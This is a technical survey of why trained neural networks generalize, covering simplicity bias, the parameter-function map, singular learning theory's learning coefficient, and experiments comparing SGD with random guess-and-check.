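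Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, on a simplified version of the task, and added noise to the past positions in training so that small errors would not build up. When the transformer could use the previous 100 positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with the longer history appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

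The ellipse method also predicted better, because a fit to 100 points suffers less from noise than a calculation from two, so Kepler's law was a reasonable basis for the network's predictions. Which law looked like the natural solution depended on the architecture, much as the length of a program depends on the language. But the evidence for this reading is weaker than in the modular-addition case. Liu and colleagues showed that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it, and they did not run removal experiments like those of Nanda and colleagues.

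### One picture, two networks

In each of these cases, the messy solution may still have been the best one available to a network of that kind. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same architecture and output but very different internal representations.

The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the software produced mutated offspring. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull, which it did with a picture that looks identical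 to the original.

Each network takes a position as input, so a neuron's activity across all positions forms a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds up the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. The whole network contains only 24 different patterns, some of which correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The SGD network has far more patterns, and none of its 12 inner layers has left-right symmetry, which appears only in the final picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network may open the mouth or close one eye, while in the SGD network it just distorts the picture.

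Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several places. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They compare this structure to spaghetti code, with the same logic copied into different files. They compare the evolved network to clean software that defines each function once.

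This is good evidence that a network can produce the right output through a bad program when a much better one fits the same architecture, but poor evidence about how often SGD leads to this. The skull is a toy case that people had selected from an enormous number of pictures. SGD trained the network on every pixel, so there were no unseen inputs on which a patchwork could do worse than a rule. Kumar and colleagues say that SGD need not always give this result, and that other methods probably give it too when they optimize for a single fixed target. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also argues that a low loss is weak evidence of a good representation, but it treats grokked modular arithmetic as strong evidence of one.

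Lehman and Stanley (2026) found in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network's internal structure matters when training continues, even if its output is already right. One of their examples is the function |x|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so two of them, one fed x and the other −x, add up to |x|. In a network built by hand this way, changing one weight can make both arms of the V-shaped graph of |x| steeper together. Networks trained from scratch mostly lack such a weight.

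Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained both kinds of network on a slightly different slope and then back on the original, using only positive inputs. They then measured the damage on negative inputs, which this training had left out. The hand-built networks were damaged much less, as were Picbreeder networks in a similar test with pictures. The new tasks had the same symmetry as the original, which suited the clean networks, and too large a change of slope could break even a clean network. Still, the experiment shows that two networks with the same behaviour can respond differently to the same further training, and that ordinary gradient steps can preserve a clean program that they would rarely have found from a random start.

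Defenders of the program view can reply that an untidy network might still run a program, just not one organized at the level of neurons. Neuroscientists once applied their usual methods to a simple microprocessor running video games, and they learned very little about the software by disabling transistors one at a time. The chip was running a program, but the program wasn't organized at the level of transistors. This is a fair warning against treating every unreadable network as a patchwork. It applies less well to the two skull networks, because Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons and at random directions in weight space, and the difference between the networks remained. The reply also weakens the hypothesis, which predicts very little if a tidy network supports it and an untidy one never counts against it.

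### Where does one program end and another begin?

The claim that training "finds a program" has an unsolved problem, even for the cleanest networks. Programs are discrete, as Dijkstra pointed out, but a network's weights vary continuously, and its output varies continuously with them.

A network could contain both the table for addition modulo 113 and the rule, and multiply the table's scores by 1 − t and the rule's by t. Only the table has any effect at t = 0, only the rule does at t = 1, and both contribute in between. As t goes from 0 to 1, the network's mechanism changes completely, but its answers stay the same because the table and the rule both always give the right answer the highest score. No value of t marks the point where one program becomes the other. Something like this happened in the real network between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so it would be pointless to ask in which epoch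 it switched.

Weight space can be divided into regions, one for each function, when the functions have a limited set of inputs and answers, as this one does. Two settings of the weights belong to the same region if the network gives the same answers with both. Researchers can therefore define the prior probability of a function, P(f), and try to measure it. But there is no agreed way to divide weight space by mechanism, so "the share of weight space that this program fills" has no exact meaning yet. Arguments that count or weigh the possible programs have the same problem, including arguments about how many of them would have unwanted goals.

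One clue is that some weight settings are special in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. At t = 0, the weights inside the rule can change freely without affecting the output, so the network behaves exactly like a smaller one without the rule. The same happens when a neuron never becomes active. Singular learning theory studies such settings, and some researchers hope to use them to properly define a "space of programs", though nobody has done so yet.

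The distinction is useful even without a sharp boundary, just as the distinction between day and night is. Restricted and excluded loss measure how much each mechanism contributes to the network's performance, and for many purposes a matter of degree is enough. But without a sharp boundary, we can't treat training as picking one item from a list.

### Is "program synthesis" the right name?

A researcher who had done a doctorate in a program-synthesis lab raised a different objection in an online discussion of these ideas, this time to the term "program synthesis". The term is about sixty years old and covers practical techniques for producing code from specifications, examples or other code. The critic thought "program induction" was closer to what the defenders meant. At first the critic also saw little in the thesis beyond the familiar remark that programs are a fancy kind of curve, so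 fitting curves and learning programs are much the same.

The defender agreed that this remark is true but said the claim is a different one. A deep network can express almost any efficient computation, and the surprising claim is that training still tends to settle on simple, composed ones. Fitting a polynomial, by contrast, is not a search over programs in any interesting sense, because the person who chose polynomials has already fixed the form of the solution. The defender avoided the word "induction" because it suggests predicting sequences, and preferred "synthesis" because gradient descent, unlike enumeration, seems to construct a program bit by bit.

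The critic was right that the term "synthesis" includes brute-force enumeration, which is a standard technique and the first one that courses on the subject teach. But the defender's answer is useful because it makes clear that the search in question works by incremental modification.

After clarifying their terms, the two disagreed about much less. The critic was surprised that anyone doubted that networks learn fairly simple solutions made of parts. The critic expected these solutions to be about as modular as living things or evolved computer programs, tidy in many ways but with some bizarre couplings and weak points. They would be simple, but not the simplest possible.

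## Why do simple functions take up more of weight space?

Trained networks may be simple partly because of the parameter-function map, which exists before training starts. In many common kinds of network, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.

Solomonoff's coin tosses show how a preference for short programs can arise without anyone building it in. Suppose a machine reads 20 random bits and ignores everything after an instruction to stop. A 5-bit program, including the stop instruction, runs whenever the first 5 bits match it, whatever the other 15 are. That happens for 32,768 of the 1,048,576 possible strings, or one in 32. A 15-bit program runs for only 32 strings, or one in 32,768. Bushnaq (2025) points out in *From SLT to AIT* that short programs are more likely here, even though every string is equally likely, because they leave more bits that don't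 matter.

Networks also have weights that don't affect their output. When a neuron never becomes active, the weights leading out of it can take any value, so a function that needs only a few neurons should leave many weights free. This is only an analogy, and the size of the effect in real networks has to be measured.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior P(f), the share of random weight settings that compute a function f, in a small network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output. The inputs and the output are all 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network has about 2,000 weights and can express almost all of these functions.

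In their largest run they drew ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes how often different words occur in a language:

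P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸)

Here r is a function's rank. The logarithm is about 88.7, so the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth about 0.011%. The formula has no parameters fitted to the data. If it holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation.

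To see which functions were common, Valle Pérez and colleagues treated each function as a string of 128 bits and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression. An algorithm reads the string from left to right and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. A string that produces a larger dictionary is more complex. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, and with measures of how easily the output flips when an input changes. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

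They also tried a task closer to ordinary image recognition, with 1,000 photographs and a four-layer network. No labelling of 1,000 photographs is likely to come up twice, so they had to approximate the probabilities. Again the more likely labellings were simpler, this time measured by how densely the boundaries between labels are packed.

### What the bound leaves open

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. Two of them had earlier worked with Kamaludin Dingle on an upper bound that applies to many maps from inputs to outputs, including the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into. For networks it reads

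P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function.

The bound holds because a common function must have a short description. Anyone who can describe the parameter-function map can work out how likely each function is and give the common ones short codes, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 then needs a code of about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the map. A function with no short description must therefore be rare. This argument works only if the map is simple, because otherwise describing the map takes far more bits than the function's code.

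The bound allows simple functions to be rare too. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, since a map that made all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely would satisfy it. The theory does imply that if some functions are much likelier than others, the likely ones must be simple. The constants also matter a great deal. One of them, *a*, sets how fast the limit on probability falls with complexity, and it has to be found by experiment because the argument doesn't determine it.

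### Which networks have the bias?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared network designs with random weights. They gave each network the coordinates of points on a two-dimensional grid, so that its outputs formed a greyscale image. The smoother the image, the simpler the function. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the image, by the order of the polynomials that do so, and by Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures largely agreed.

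Nearly every random ReLU network produced a simple picture, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Networks whose neurons use other curves, such as the S-shaped tanh or a sine wave, produced much more complex pictures as their depth or weights increased. This is partly because doubling a ReLU neuron's weights only doubles its output, while doubling a tanh neuron's weights makes its response steeper.

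Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept the pictures simple. Multiplying signals together, as a transformer's attention layers do, made the pictures more complex. The number of neurons per layer had no effect. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, also produced fairly simple sequences of text symbols, and how simple they were depended on the type of neuron.

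Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias toward low or high frequencies. With random weights, it produces images that look like television static. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless on new inputs. So gradient descent by itself does not make every network generalize well.

A bias towards simple functions also makes complex functions harder to learn. In another experiment, networks had to add up several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by M, and report whether it was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fit all the training examples and failed on new ones. Teney and colleagues then tried other kinds of neuron, and tuned a multiplier that raised the complexity of the functions the networks compute with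 random weights. Some of these networks learned all three versions, and the best multiplier was higher for the harder ones. But some kinds of neuron failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity isn't enough for a network to learn the task.

### How strong does the bias have to be?

Each simple function may be more likely than each complex one, but there are far more complex ones. The number of functions with a description of K bits roughly doubles with each extra bit. If P(f) halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.9K), a random network is 256 times as likely to have a complexity of 100 bits as one of 20.

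In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested how much this matters. They again used functions of seven bits, but with ten-layer tanh networks, in which the spread of the random weights controls the strength of the bias. When the spread is large, these networks enter a chaotic regime, where tiny differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

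With a spread of 1, the networks behaved much like ReLU networks, and all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a spread of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions, so random networks nearly always computed a complex one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the chaotic networks did much worse. They tended to learn functions more complex than the correct one, while the other networks often learned functions that were too simple. When the correct function was very complex, both did badly. On standard sets of images, a larger spread and more layers also led to worse generalization.

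This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the bias themselves. It doesn't fully isolate the bias, because training also started from the larger weights, which may have affected which solution it reached. That alternative is less likely given a check by Teney and colleagues, who started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones and found that it did not end in a complex solution.

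The result matters for counting arguments, which rely on how many possible networks have some property. Even if a bias makes each simple function vastly more likely than each complex one, complex functions can still be more likely in total because there are so many more of them. Someone who answers a counting argument by pointing to a simplicity bias therefore has to say how strong the bias is. In ordinary networks, on these small problems, it seems to be just about strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Mingard, Rees and colleagues could not find a way to make it significantly stronger.

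The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than the others. Pakman and colleagues regard this as a consequence of simplicity bias. They note that how well a network generalizes depends on the new data as well as on the network. Networks with a simplicity bias will generalize well when the world is simple in the same way. Whether SGD finds functions in proportion to P(f) is a separate question.

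### Measuring volume near a solution

P(f) is easy to define when outputs are zeros and ones. When outputs can vary continuously, an exact function usually takes up no volume. In the toy network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, for example, the weights that compute f(x) = x form a curve, which has no area. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures how much of the weight space near a solution has almost the same loss.

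The simplest example has one weight, w, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and works best at 0. If the loss is w², it is below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the interval. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, which is 10% of the interval. For a loss below 0.00000001, the shares are 0.01% and 1%, so the share for w⁴ is now a hundred times larger instead of ten.

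In general, the share of the interval with a loss below ε is ε^(1/2) in the first case and ε^(1/4) in the second. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, written λ. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as we demand a better fit.

In a model with many weights, each weight with an ordinary w² effect adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that matter, though weights that matter only slightly, as in the w⁴ case, count for less.

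The shape of the set of solutions matters too. The two-weight network computes the zero function whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form two lines that cross. The crossing is a singularity, the kind of point singular learning theory is named after. The solutions for f(x) = x form smooth curves with no crossing. Both sets have a learning coefficient of 1/2, but there is extra volume around the crossing, so random weights landed in the band around zero about 3.4 times as often as in the band around one. With bands a hundred times narrower, the ratio is about 6.7.

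Watanabe's free-energy formula shows how the coefficient affects a Bayesian learner. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example at the best point in some region of weight space, and the logarithm is the natural one. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so a lower F is better. If two regions fit equally well, only their coefficients matter. With 10,000 examples, a region with a coefficient of 1/4 is about 10,000^(1/4), or ten, times as likely as one with a coefficient of 1/2. This is the same factor of ten as before, because 10,000 examples let the learner detect differences in loss of about 0.0001.

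If two regions don't fit the data equally well, which one is more probable depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region's loss is higher by 0.001 but its coefficient is lower by 10. This simpler, less accurate region is more probable up to about 117,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is. A Bayesian learner can therefore favor a wrong solution for a long time before switching, because more of weight space lies close to the wrong solution.

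### Is the learning coefficient a program length?

The formula penalizes complexity through λ, which is not necessarily the length of a program. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies λ in a setting that contains actual programs. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's instructions from a tape, but the tape can be unreliable. An instruction might read "left" 99% of the time and "right" 1% of the time, drawn afresh at each reading. The possible tapes form a continuous space, and ordinary programs are the points where every instruction is certain. Programs that solve the task have the lowest possible loss, and the learning coefficient, λ, at each one depends on how badly small chances of misreading its instructions affect the answer.

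Misreading an instruction that the program never uses doesn't change the answer, so that instruction adds nothing to the coefficient. Short programs had the same advantage in the machine with 20 random bits. The way a program works also matters. In this setting the loss behaves like the square of the chance of a wrong answer. If a single misreading ruins the answer, that chance is proportional to the probability of misreading, w, and the loss behaves like w². If the program instead carries out the same step three times and takes a majority vote, it takes two misreadings to ruin the answer. The chance of a wrong answer is then about 3w², and the loss behaves like w⁴.

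Voting has the drawback of requiring extra instructions, but the example still shows that length alone doesn't determine the coefficient. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet concludes that the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning extends beyond short descriptions to programs that correct their own errors.

It follows that two programs can compute exactly the same function and still have different coefficients. With enough data, a Bayesian learner will then favour one of them. This partly addresses the problem of dividing weight space among mechanisms, because the learning coefficient allows a comparison of the volume around each mechanism, although it doesn't mark the boundaries between them. There is no general definition of "internal structure" to test against, so Murfet and Troiani use worked examples to support the link between a program's structure and its geometry. They also expect the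 smaller terms in the formula to matter for programs, so the coefficient alone may not determine which program the learner favours.

Bushnaq hoped for a closer connection. In *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, a sketch from February 2025, he proposed that Bayesian learning is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, memory and running time, at least for networks that feed their output back in as input, as language models do when they write. The learning coefficient of these networks would be "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity, while for networks that run only once it would be closer to the size of a circuit.

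In the discussion of *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, a specialist in singular learning theory saw no reason for program length to appear in the learning coefficient unless someone put it there. In a continuous space of models, the prior affects only a constant term in the free energy, while the learning coefficient multiplies log n. Bushnaq answered that a network can simulate a universal machine, and that every bit of program it doesn't need leaves some weights free, so the preference for short programs is already in the weights. They eventually agreed that program length sets only an upper limit on the coefficient. The coefficient can be lower, because a network may have easier ways to make a prediction than simulating a computer.

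Bushnaq later added a note that the sketch contains many mistakes and that a newer post, *From SLT to AIT*, replaces it. The new post proves a more limited result, which compares a Bayesian learner with any setting of the weights that predicts well. If one millionth of weight space, or about 2⁻²⁰, gives nearly the same predictions as that setting on every possible input, the learner's total error will exceed the setting's by at most about 20 bits, plus a small allowance for each example. Unlike standard singular learning theory, the proof doesn't assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it also covers a network given unfamiliar inputs. But it limits only the total error, so all 20 bits could fall on the first few unfamiliar inputs.

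Whether a network's prior resembles a prior over programs is still open. Bushnaq thinks a universal machine could imitate any network with modest overhead, but he doubts that the reverse holds for every kind of network. His definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. Even for transformers that can simulate a universal machine, he has found the proof harder than he expected. One difficulty is stopping the unused weights from interfering with the program when they take arbitrary values. This gap is serious because the argument relies on those weights being free to vary.

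### Does the theory explain generalization?

The summary of a talk by Jesse Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents singular learning theory as an explanation of why neural networks generalize. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain this. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. It has more parameters than it needs and meets the theory's conditions, so the theory applies to it as much as to a neural network.

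Which functions take up more of weight space depends on how the learner uses its weights. If each weight is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a single weight is within 0.01 of zero 1% of the time, but the product of five weights is that close to zero 51% of the time. Suppose a polynomial learner uses a product of five weights as the coefficient of x⁴ and a single weight as the constant term. Random settings will then often have almost no x⁴ term. If the two are swapped, the constant term will often be close to zero instead. Both learners favour functions that fill a lot of weight space, as the theory predicts, but those functions differ between the two learners. Which learner generalizes better depends on the data.

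One reader of Skalse's post replied that many settings of his learner compute the zero function, so singular learning theory may well count that function as simple, though the reader hadn't worked out the coefficients. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that Skalse's preferred approach is closer to how people do deep learning in practice. But he thought it could also count as part of singular learning theory, since it is about how models of this kind learn. Defenders of the theory also conceded that they don't know what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

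That concession covers most of Skalse's point. The theory is valuable because it derives a fact about Bayesian learning from a fact about geometry. But it doesn't explain why the functions with low coefficients should be the ones that describe photographs or language. Explaining that requires facts about particular architectures, such as those Teney and colleagues collected, and about the world.

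Another objection is that the free-energy formula becomes exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob warns that with finite data the error can be very large for networks with many weights, perhaps even exponential in the number of weights. The theory also requires the singularity to remain exact however much data arrives, which is a strong assumption about a messy real-world task.

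### Simple by whose standard?

"Simple" has had several meanings so far, and they can conflict. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after division by 4" is a very short program, but it is complex by the frequency measure because the answer keeps switching as the sum grows. ReLU networks failed on this version of the task. So the simplicity bias of a ReLU network is roughly a bias toward outputs that change smoothly with the inputs, not a general bias toward short programs.

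People's sense of simplicity overlaps with the Bayesian one in basic cases. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, participants chose which of two shapes best accounted for data points on a screen. When the shapes were a line and a dot, they often chose the dot even if the points were slightly closer to the line. An ideal Bayesian learner also gives the simpler shape an advantage when the evidence is weak.

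The overlap is much less reliable for tasks that people care about. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each next to a band of colour. The correct answer was proportional to the digit and, in the training data, also to the strength of the colour, so a network could do well using either. Networks biased towards very simple functions used the colour. Those biased towards moderate complexity were best at recognising the digits, and an even stronger bias towards complexity made them worse again.

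*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes from cases like this that learning methods should avoid the simplest solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. A very simple solution that seems to work on such a problem probably relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere.

"Read the digit" is a simple instruction for people only because they already know what digits look like, and a network's random weights don't contain that knowledge. A rule based on colour is simpler for the network because it needs only a straight-line relationship, while a rule for reading digits has to work for every way of writing a 7.

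## Would random guessing find the same networks?

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. To find out whether training preserves this bias, researchers compare the networks that SGD produces with those that guess and check would produce, which means drawing random weights until a network fits the same data. If the two match, the parameter-function map accounts for most of the inductive bias. Otherwise, SGD's path through weight space must add a bias of its own.

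### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues made an unusually detailed comparison in 2020. In their main task, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated each way of labelling the 100 test images as a separate function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a large network can produce any of them while getting every training image right. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from different random starts and counted how often each labelling came up. They compared these frequencies with the labellings' posterior probabilities, the frequencies that guess and check would give.

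The two sets of numbers agreed closely. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of both SGD's results and the posterior. The two probabilities for each of these labellings usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average labelling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, against 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with pictures of clothing and with film reviews, and the agreement became closer as they added training data.

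They also found what they call second-order differences. Adam and Adagrad, two variants of SGD, gave very similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Increasing Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the step size lowered it to 2.14%. An error rate that more than doubles matters a great deal to an engineer, but a network with no useful bias would get about half the test images wrong, so the optimizer's settings explain little of why these networks generalize at all.

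### An infinitely wide stand-in

Mingard and colleagues could not run guess and check itself, because with 10,000 training images it would practically never succeed. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process instead. A network's output is a sum of contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and the layer is very wide, this sum follows a bell curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any set of images x₁, …, xₙ follow a joint bell curve:

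(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) ~ N(0, K)

Here K is a table of how strongly the network's outputs on each pair of images tend to rise and fall together. It depends on the architecture, and a computer can calculate it without drawing any weights. Once the outputs on the training images are fixed, the computer can sample the outputs on the test images directly.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and Pakman and colleagues object that this approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers because of this requirement. They cite earlier checks in which the approximation described finite random networks well, but also a study that sampled finite networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD.

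Guess and check accepts any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly. The Gaussian process used in its place had a stricter requirement in the comparison with the closest match, where its outputs on the training images had to be near +1 or −1. SGD trained networks toward the same targets, so the match may be partly due to both methods avoiding borderline outputs. When Mingard and colleagues used a posterior that only required correct labels, they needed a further approximation, and the match was looser but still strong.

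### What would agreement show?

If SGD produces each function as often as guess and check does, a weighted draw describes the results of training well. A uniform draw does not fit them, because a million uniform draws from 10³⁰ labellings would almost certainly never produce the same one twice, whereas a few tens of labellings dominated the real training runs.

Even if the results agreed, SGD would still be a local process, because each of its runs followed local slopes. The networks could still work by different mechanisms.

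Most later studies compare only average accuracy, which is weaker evidence because two methods can both get 90% of new images right and make completely different mistakes.

### Guessing with a handful of images

If good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the training data, as the volume hypothesis claims, the choice of optimizer should matter little. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with 13 optimizers, two of which did not use gradients, and every resulting network generalized far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check instead of an optimizer. With very few training examples, the networks it found were about as accurate on new data as those trained with SGD.

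Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of this result to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. In one test, a small image-recognition network learned to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart using 16 training images. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 successful networks for each method. When SGD started from the original weights, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, it got 83.6% of new images right, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD got 96.3%.

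The larger starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs. As soon as an image is labeled correctly, its loss is close to zero and its gradients almost vanish, so training nearly stops while the boundary between the two digits is still close to some training images. Guess and check gains nothing from smaller weights, because multiplying a whole layer of this ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted label.

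Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks made no training errors, yet almost all of them did better on new images after SGD. SGD therefore keeps changing a network that already fits the training images, and tends to move the decision boundary away from them.

Still, guess and check got about 83% right where coin tosses would get 50%, so the architecture alone provides a lot of the generalization in this test. But Peleg and Hein never ran guess and check on more than 32 training images, because it soon takes too much computation. Someone labelling 32 images by tossing coins would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

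### A proof about width and depth

When Peleg and Hein made their networks wider, SGD did better but guess and check did about the same. When they made the networks deeper, guess and check did worse. Alexander and colleagues studied the same question in matrix factorization, a simplified model in which they could prove theorems.

The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of the table's entries. In their experiments on width, the table had five rows and five columns and there were 15 measurements, which is too few to determine 25 arbitrary numbers. But the hidden table had rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Only nine numbers in such a table are free, so a learner that prefers low rank can fill in what the measurements leave out. In its basic form, the "network" is a product of d matrices:

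W = W_d · … · W₂ · W₁

Here d is the depth, and the width k is the size of the inner matrices. L_train is the error on the measurements, and L_gen is the error on everything the measurements leave open. Guess and check accepts a draw when L_train is below a threshold ε_train, and the draw generalizes if L_gen is below another threshold, ε_gen. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the theorem about width says

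P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen) = O(1/√k)

The first term is the chance that an accepted draw generalizes, and the second is the chance that a draw generalizes whether or not it is accepted. The difference between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so in a very wide network, fitting the measurements barely changes a draw's chance of generalizing to the rest of the table.

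This happens because each entry of W is a sum over many random paths through the network. As the width grows, the 25 entries become independent, normally distributed numbers, so 15 measurements give no information about the ten remaining directions. Mingard and colleagues relied on the same infinite-width limit, but it does less damage there because the table K still links the outputs for similar images. The theorem shows that the limit can remove a network's useful bias altogether.

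The theorem about depth says

1 − P(L_gen < c·ε_train | L_train < ε_train) = O(1/d)

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the depth. The left side is the chance that an accepted draw fails to generalize, and it goes to zero as the network gets deeper. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. If each matrix stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten matrices would stretch it about 58 times as much. A product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one, like the hidden table.

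Depth helps here because the theorem assumes a hidden table of the kind that deep products favour. It also covers only linear networks and rescales the weights to keep the product at a fixed size. Given these restrictions, it doesn't contradict Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurt guess and check on images. Their deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance, which suggests that random weights gave them more complex functions. The theorem about width allows some non-linear neurons, such as tanh, but not ReLU. It also keeps ε_train fixed as the network grows, so guess and check might still work with a stricter check.

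### Measuring volume without guessing

The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, can estimate what guess and check would find without waiting for a lucky guess. It changes a few weights at a time and sorts the networks it visits by their training and test accuracy. Each visit to a category increases a penalty that makes a return less likely, until the algorithm visits common and rare categories equally often. If one category's final penalty is a million times as heavy as another's, that category fills about a million times as much of weight space.

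Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used this method on a small network that had to separate points on spirals. Among weights with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better still. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the method to several other tasks and found that typical networks with a low training loss often did at least as well as networks trained by SGD. This advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared in wide enough networks.

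Peleg and Hein found guessing worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues found it as good or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, and tested training sets of sizes in between. They used three networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The base network had about 76,000 weights, the second had an extra layer, and the third had a wider layer that made it about twice as large as the base. They trained each network on 30, 300 or 600 examples to sort images into ten classes.

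The table gives the percentage of new images that each method got right. Each cell lists the results for the base, deeper and wider networks, in that order. "Gradient descent" uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses small batches.

| Images | Training examples | Random draw | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5 / 29.5 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 55.2 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 46.2 / 58.0 |
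| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6 / 70.5 / 68.7 | 83.2 / 78.8 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 83.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 80.0 / 87.3 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 / 32.4 / 33.4 | 58.8 / 53.6 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 49.9 / 59.0 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 / 61.5 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 69.4 / 67.6 / 76.9 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 72.4 / 79.8 |

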